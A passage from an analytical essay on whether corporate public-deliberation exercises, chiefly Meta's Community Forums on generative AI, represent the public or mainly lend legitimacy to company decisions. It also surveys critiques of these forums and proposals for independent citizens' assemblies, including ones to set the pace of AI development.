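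The company had therefore waived the threshold when voters agreed with its position and applied the threshold when they didn't. But it had announced the rule beforehand, and 0.07% of users is a poor basis for a decision affecting all of them, since people who vote on a privacy policy probably care more about privacy than most. A representative sample largely avoids this problem, so the 1,545 people in Meta's 2023 forum may well be a better guide to what users want than 668,872 volunteers. However, the forums have no equivalent of the 30% rule, so no level of support obliges Meta to adopt a proposal.

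### What Meta credits to the forums

Meta writes that the forums "inform" its products and policies, and it has named some results, most of them in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*.

| What Meta credits to a forum | Can an outsider see it? | Does it fit what participants wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection in public worlds on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform (2022 forum) | Yes | Loosely, since many of the proposals were about members-only spaces |
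| Notices to users about AI use (2023 forum) | Yes | Yes, they wanted to know what data a chatbot was using |
| Its approach to chatbot memory (2023 forum) | Partly: users can see the controls but not the strategy behind them | Yes, where users know about the memory and can delete it |
| A more neutral default for AI agents (2023 forum) | Hardly, because Meta doesn't explain what "neutral" means | Unclear |

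Meta is most specific about mute assist, saying that the metaverse forum played "a direct role" in it. An outsider can check that the feature exists, but not that Meta built it because of the forum. Meta may already have been planning it, and testing the claim would require something like a planning document from before the forum, which Meta has not published. The notices could also have several causes, since the Oversight Board was pressing Meta to label AI-generated content around the same time. Anthropic's single principle on disability is easier to trace because the company named the text it had taken from the public constitution.

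When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published the results of the 2024 forum, it announced that Meta would disclose more about what it did with the findings, and that the lab would hold calls to tell past participants. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, only summarises what participants supported and calls the findings "a helpful perspective". It names no product decision that followed from them.

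### What Meta did next

Another way to look for influence is to compare the forums' results with what Meta later did.

In January 2025 Meta announced that its assistant, Meta AI, would remember details from users' conversations in the United States and Canada. Users could delete these memories, an arrangement close to the version of chatbot memory that participants in the 2023 forum had liked best. But Meta AI would also personalise its answers with information from users' Facebook and Instagram accounts, such as their location and the videos they had watched. Meta offered no way to opt out of this, although most American participants had supported using online activity only if the user gave permission.

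Since December 2025 Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI to select the advertisements and posts they see, in most of the countries where it operates. It notified users in advance and promised not to use conversations about sensitive subjects such as health or religion for advertising. People who use Meta AI can't opt out of this either. The forum gives less guidance on this practice. Meta describes an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best experience", as long as users know. Notifying users meets that condition, but someone who wants a chatbot to remember their diet doesn't necessarily want to see advertisements based on it.

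Meta's chatbot rules conflicted with its forum's views most clearly on romance. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, said that the passages were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The rules also allowed romantic role-play with adults. Large majorities in the 2023 forum had wanted to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, and Meta reports that they stressed the needs of vulnerable users, which it says "informed our product strategy". It was obvious without a forum that chatbots shouldn't flirt with children, but Meta's rules also contradicted the forum's clear answer on adults.

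These mismatches don't show that Meta ignored the forums. Its staff may have read the results but given more weight to revenue, competition or what users actually do with chatbots. The people who wrote the rules on romance may never have seen them. Participants in another set of countries had also been more favourable to human-like AI in 2024. And a non-binding forum can still improve a decision, even when its recommendations aren't all followed. Outsiders can't tell these possibilities apart, because Meta doesn't have to explain why it departed from the forums' views, whereas it must respond publicly when it rejects a recommendation from the Oversight Board.

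None of the six companies in the Industry-Wide Forum of 2025 appears to have publicly promised to act on the findings, or to explain why if it doesn't. Meta's commitment to "periodically update the impact" of its forums comes closest, but it doesn't oblige Meta to mention the proposals it turned down.

### Six levels of power

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to compare such arrangements. Their Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, measure how much decision-making power a company or government has handed over. (Two of the fourteen authors worked at Meta.)

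| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing: the company decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the company, which interprets the results as it wishes |
| L2 | Produces a decision ready to implement, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible and within the agreed scope |
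| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under set conditions, such as plans to release a new model |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes, within a system of checks and balances |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums at L1. Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2023 experiment, was arguably a move from L0 to L1. The Oversight Board's rulings on single posts reach L4, while its policy opinions are at L1. A level applies only within a given area, so L4 over a couple of hundred posts may matter less than L2 over the rules for a chatbot. The levels also don't measure how well a process represents the public, and Ovadya and colleagues point out that the Board was never meant to represent it. Facebook's user votes would arguably have been at L3, but low turnout kept them at L1.

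Anthropic's experiment would have needed little more to reach L2. It already produced principles that Anthropic could use in training, but it lacked a procedure, fixed beforehand, for merging and rewording the public's statements and for accepting or rejecting the result. Ovadya and colleagues write that it could have reached L3 with a binding commitment to adopt the outcome.

Meta's forums are further away, because they measure support for proposals rather than produce a finished policy. Meta could get there by writing the proposals as product rules and announcing in advance that any rule with, say, 70% support in a country will take effect there, unless it breaks the law or fails a published safety test. Removing the veto would make it L3. To reach L4, Meta would also have to commit to holding a forum whenever it planned a change such as giving its chatbot a new kind of personal data.

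Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company can bind itself to a bad decision if participants are poorly informed or don't represent the people affected. The 2023 forum held short discussions in only four countries, which seems a weak basis for a binding decision about a product used around the world. Another objection is that people should be free to choose for themselves how they use AI. Ovadya and colleagues mostly agree, but think the case for a collective decision is stronger when a choice affects other people or when those affected can't easily opt out.

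By that test, there is a stronger case for a public vote on personalisation without an opt-out than on memory that users can delete, which hardly needs one. Under an L2 process, Meta could still have introduced such personalisation, but only by using a veto whose grounds it had set out beforehand.

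## Do these exercises represent the public, or lend legitimacy to corporate decisions?

The more power a company gives a forum, the more it matters who takes part. Chang and colleagues claim that participants in Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots were "highly representative" and that the results are therefore "generalizable to the general population of each country". The way YouGov recruited the participants gives some reason to doubt this.

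### Who turned up in 2023

YouGov runs panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys online, so anyone who hadn't joined one couldn't take part. The number of people then fell at every step.

| Step | People | Share of those surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 16,344 | 100% |
| Said they were interested | 5,476 | 34% |
| Received an invitation | 3,974 | 24% |
| Took part and answered the final survey | 1,545 | 9% |

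The final share (9.4% by Stanford's count) slightly understates the response, because YouGov held back 1,502 of the interested people as a control group. If it had invited them too, and they had turned up at the same rate, still only about 13% of the panel members surveyed would have taken part.

Weighting can partly correct for unrepresentative samples. YouGov used raking, which counts people from under-represented groups more heavily, adjusting for one characteristic at a time and repeating the process until the weighted sample matches the population on all of them. YouGov weighted by age, gender and education, and also by race in the United States.

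Suppose that half of a country's adults are graduates, but 80 of a forum's 100 participants are. Weighting corrects for this by counting each graduate as 0.625 of a person and each non-graduate as 2.5. If 70% of the graduates and 50% of the non-graduates at the forum support a proposal, weighting lowers overall support from 66% to 60%. But the weighted figure is only right if the non-graduates at the forum think like non-graduates in general. If 70% of the country's graduates but only 30% of its non-graduates support the proposal, true support is 50%, and weighting has removed only 6 points of a 16-point error.

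People who give up part of a weekend to discuss chatbots probably differ from others of the same age and education. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after its release, which is probably well above the share among the public. YouGov's weighting didn't adjust for prior use. Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users mostly had similar views, so the effect on most results may be small. Where they differed, non-users were generally more cautious, especially about letting chatbots be offensive. The published figures may therefore make the public look slightly more permissive than it is.

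Chang and colleagues check whether participants' opinions were typical by comparing them with the control group's. But everyone in the control group had also volunteered, so this comparison can't settle the question. A comparison with the nearly 10,900 people who answered the first survey and weren't interested in the forum would be more informative.

Even the comparison between volunteers had a problem in Germany, where participants and the control group already disagreed on 13 of the 36 proposals. The other countries had between one and three differences each, roughly what chance would produce. For example, German participants were warier of chatbots that use people's online activity, rating the idea 4.04 out of 10, compared with 4.98 in the control group. YouGov had weighted both groups by age, gender and education, so these can't easily explain the gap. More likely, the Germans who attended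 a weekend of discussion had different opinions from those who only had to fill in another survey.

Chang and colleagues call the German differences small and note that both groups leaned the same way on each proposal. But a gap of almost a point is larger than most of the changes the forum produced. The results are decent evidence of what interested people with internet access think after a discussion. Extending them to every adult in Germany requires assuming that these people are representative, and the data give some reason to reject that assumption.

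Ordinary polls have some of the same weaknesses, and other experiments in public input on AI have had worse ones. Collective Constitutional AI left out everyone outside the United States and anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, although a chatbot's rules may affect them too. OpenAI's grantees had trouble with online recruitment.

A government can recruit beyond survey panels. According to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers for a deliberation on deepfakes and chose 447 people by lottery, and a law followed. Some self-selection remained because people could ignore the message.

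### Hundreds of participants, a billion users

Meta's AI assistant has about a billion monthly users, and the 2023 forum had 393 American participants. That sounds hopeless, but the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

The margin of sampling error is about 5 percentage points either way for 393 people and about 1 point for 10,000. Weighting makes both somewhat wider. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang and OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba discussed how a sample can be accurate without being inclusive, since samples of 1,000 and 10,000 people tend to give similar results but most people were never invited to take part.

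Small samples give imprecise estimates for small groups. About 40 of the American participants were aged 18 to 24, so estimates of that group's views have a margin of error of around 15 percentage points. YouGov recruited only adults, so the forum on chatbot companionship had no direct input from children, the users whom Meta's rules on romance most obviously endangered.

Researchers can read the transcripts when a few hundred people talk in small groups, but no research team could read a million conversations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that AI summaries could let tens of thousands of people take part while keeping the small groups, which would make the process more representative. More participants would help represent small minorities, but 50,000 volunteers can be as unrepresentative of the public as 500.

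In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore goes much further, proposing that chatbots ask their own users what AI should be for and what it should never do. Landemore acknowledges a problem with letting AI summarise the answers. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. Some models were more secular or individualist than any society. A summary by such a model could omit the views least familiar to it without anyone noticing. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but the same few companies would still control the models.

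Even a perfect summary of what participants said leaves out the views of everyone who wasn't asked. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) discuss the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that such forums require the rest of the public to defer blindly to a few participants: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Deliberative Polling worsens this problem because it is meant to change participants' minds. If it succeeds, they end up with opinions that the public they represent doesn't share, for reasons most people have never heard.

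### The charge of legitimation

Critics who think these exercises make corporate decisions look democratic would object even if recruitment were better and the votes were fair. Meta chose the countries for its 2023 forum, helped to choose the topic and kept the right to decide what to do with the answers. Participants discussed which principles should guide AI's engagement with users, which presupposes that Meta will build and release chatbots. Meta can cite participants' support if they like its plans, or go ahead without their support and still say that it consulted the public.

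In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell (2025) argues that companies have an incentive to hand over the decisions they would rather not make. OpenAI's call for its 2023 grants suggested questions such as when a chatbot should criticise public figures. Such questions are a nuisance to an AI company because any answer will annoy somebody. The call did not include questions about who decides when to release a new model or who gets the money.

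Farrell, drawing on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, explains that a representative sample resembles the public as a map resembles a country, and can give accurate information about it. But the public never authorised the participants to act on its behalf and can't hold them to account afterwards, when they have probably dispersed before anyone objects to their conclusions.

The most conspicuous omission from Meta's forums is the pace of AI development, which none of them appears to have asked about. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In another poll, cited in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), 63% favoured pausing AI development and the construction of data centres until safeguards were in place.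 These are quick answers to differently worded questions. Some people might change their minds after hearing about the benefits they would have to wait for, or about competition with China, and Deliberative Polling is designed to find out whether they do.

Malkin and Alnemr compare projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, looking at each project's purpose and remit as well as how the discussion ran. A discussion can be fair and well informed even if its remit excludes the most important choices.

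Petit and Oleart give the most detailed account of how that happens, although they studied public bodies rather than companies. They attended every session of two citizens' panels, one of 150 people that the European Commission convened on virtual worlds in 2023 and one of 60 that Belgium convened on AI in 2024. The Commission asked its panel how to develop "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, which excluded the question of whether the EU should be developing them at all. Participants watched a promotional video from Renault but were shown no critical view to balance it. An improv comedy troupe answered their questions alongside the experts. On the last weekend, one participant still had to ask what the metaverse was.

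The panel on virtual worlds made 23 recommendations. More than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market, while only one mentioned binding legislation and one mentioned penalties for companies. Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing" because the results lent public support to policies that large technology companies had already helped to shape.

The evidence that the agenda was restricted is strong, because anyone can read the question the Commission set. The evidence that the agenda produced the recommendations is weaker. There was no second panel with a broader question to compare, and people who volunteer to spend three weekends on virtual worlds might well want Europe to invest in them regardless of the question.

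Some critics also fear that voluntary exercises will forestall regulation. Austin describes a similar risk with the safety body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up. They modelled it on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, which a government agency oversees, but nothing comparable would oversee the new body. A company could likewise use a forum to tell lawmakers that the public has already had its say. The worry is plausible, but neither Austin nor Petit and Oleart identify a law that a company's forum delayed or weakened.

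### What the defenders reply

Outside advisers vetted the briefing materials, and Fishkin and his Stanford colleagues published the results, including those that cast doubt on their own claims, such as the German discrepancies. If Meta had wanted only good publicity, it could have paid for a more flattering exercise. The vetting and publication do not give participants control of the agenda, but they make it harder for Meta to misrepresent what participants said.

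In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), Alice Siu defends the forums as a way to catch mistakes that a company's own staff would miss. The article opens with the reports about Meta's internal chatbot rules, which is an awkward example because Meta had already held two forums on AI by then. Siu treats the forums as a complement to the law, conceding that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and calling on policymakers to create frameworks that encourage public deliberation.

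Siu is also open about what companies gain from these exercises. The Industry-Wide Forum is supposed to help them "build trust and legitimacy with users", and public input is meant "not to slow innovation". So the critics are right that legitimacy is one of the aims. That isn't damning in itself, since a company earns some legitimacy when it changes its product because of what people told it, but Meta can show few such changes.

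Ovadya and colleagues make a different case for processes outside government. They argue that national governments will struggle to steer AI alone, because it develops quickly and companies can play one jurisdiction against another. A company can start with advisory processes and hand over more power later. OpenAI left that possibility open in 2023, when it said its experiments were not intended to be binding, "at least for now". More than three years later, they are still not binding. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on the grants, writes that the programme "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

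The Collective Intelligence Project runs its Global Dialogues itself. This partly answers the complaint that companies set the agenda, but it also means that no company has to act on the results.

Farrell criticises these exercises but rejects the idea that they are just window-dressing. He has met many people in the field who sincerely believe in the work and have to fight for resources inside their organisations. In *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, asks whether processes commissioned by the companies they are meant to govern are just "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking", but she still regards them as building blocks.

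Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, doubt that more deliberation is the right approach. They would put more weight on lasting groups with a stake in the outcome. Their example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donor families, and they eventually reached a compromise that most could accept. Those groups could keep up the pressure, which a sample that disbands after a weekend can't do. But reaching the compromise took a decade, and a chatbot may change several times in a year.

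### Taking it out of the companies' hands

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, September 2026) called for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already proposed a global assembly on AI and cited Meta's forum as a precedent.

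The new proposal puts the missing question of pace at the centre. Landemore and Tang think that AI companies are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare, because a hare is certain and the others might leave first. The stag is a pace of development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead over competitors. Some invented payoffs for one company show how this works:

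| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. The company therefore needs good evidence that its rival is keeping to the agreement, but doesn't need a world government to enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access to their systems, but Landemore and Tang argue that a rival won't trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who use the companies' own definitions of risk. Every side could believe their assembly's account of whether the companies were keeping to the agreement.

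A lot depends on the value of 3 assigned to winning the race. If it were 5, winning would be worth more than a shared slowdown, so racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and assurance would achieve nothing. According to Hendrix, President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which sounds much closer to 5 than to 3.

It is also unclear how much ordinary people could observe for themselves. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* (August 2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should accept, but not to diagnosing technical incidents. An assembly could set a limit, but it would need experts to determine whether a company had exceeded it, and people in Washington and Beijing would want to know who had chosen those experts.

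Having independent organisers run the exercises would address the complaint that companies choose the questions and the countries, but the European panels show that organisers with no product to sell can also narrow a discussion. Selecting participants by lottery could improve on YouGov's panels, as long as enough of those selected agreed to take part. Lafont's objection would remain, since a few people would be speaking for billions who hadn't followed the discussion.

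Landemore's August plan would reach more people but be somewhat less independent of the companies. It would begin with a consultation through their own chatbots, because no government can reach so many people so quickly. Online discussions would follow, then national assemblies and a global one, ideally convened by the United Nations, which could amend or replace the earlier results. The first stage would miss people who avoid chatbots, who are probably among those who most want to slow AI down. Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them.

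The resulting global constitution for AI would have about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. Landemore expects that countries and companies that refuse to take part would lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. But other governments and companies would have to impose those penalties, so the problem of getting them to cooperate would remain.

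Other proposals accept closer ties to government or industry in exchange for giving the public a defined role. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes an American council of 100 representative members, who would train for three months, serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models. The public would have time to learn who the members were, although industry experts would help write their training materials. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. One of five options in Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is to have citizens review AI summits and scientific reports. Those citizens would know who was supposed to listen to them, but their audience would largely be the governments that Landemore and Tang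 want to keep at a distance.
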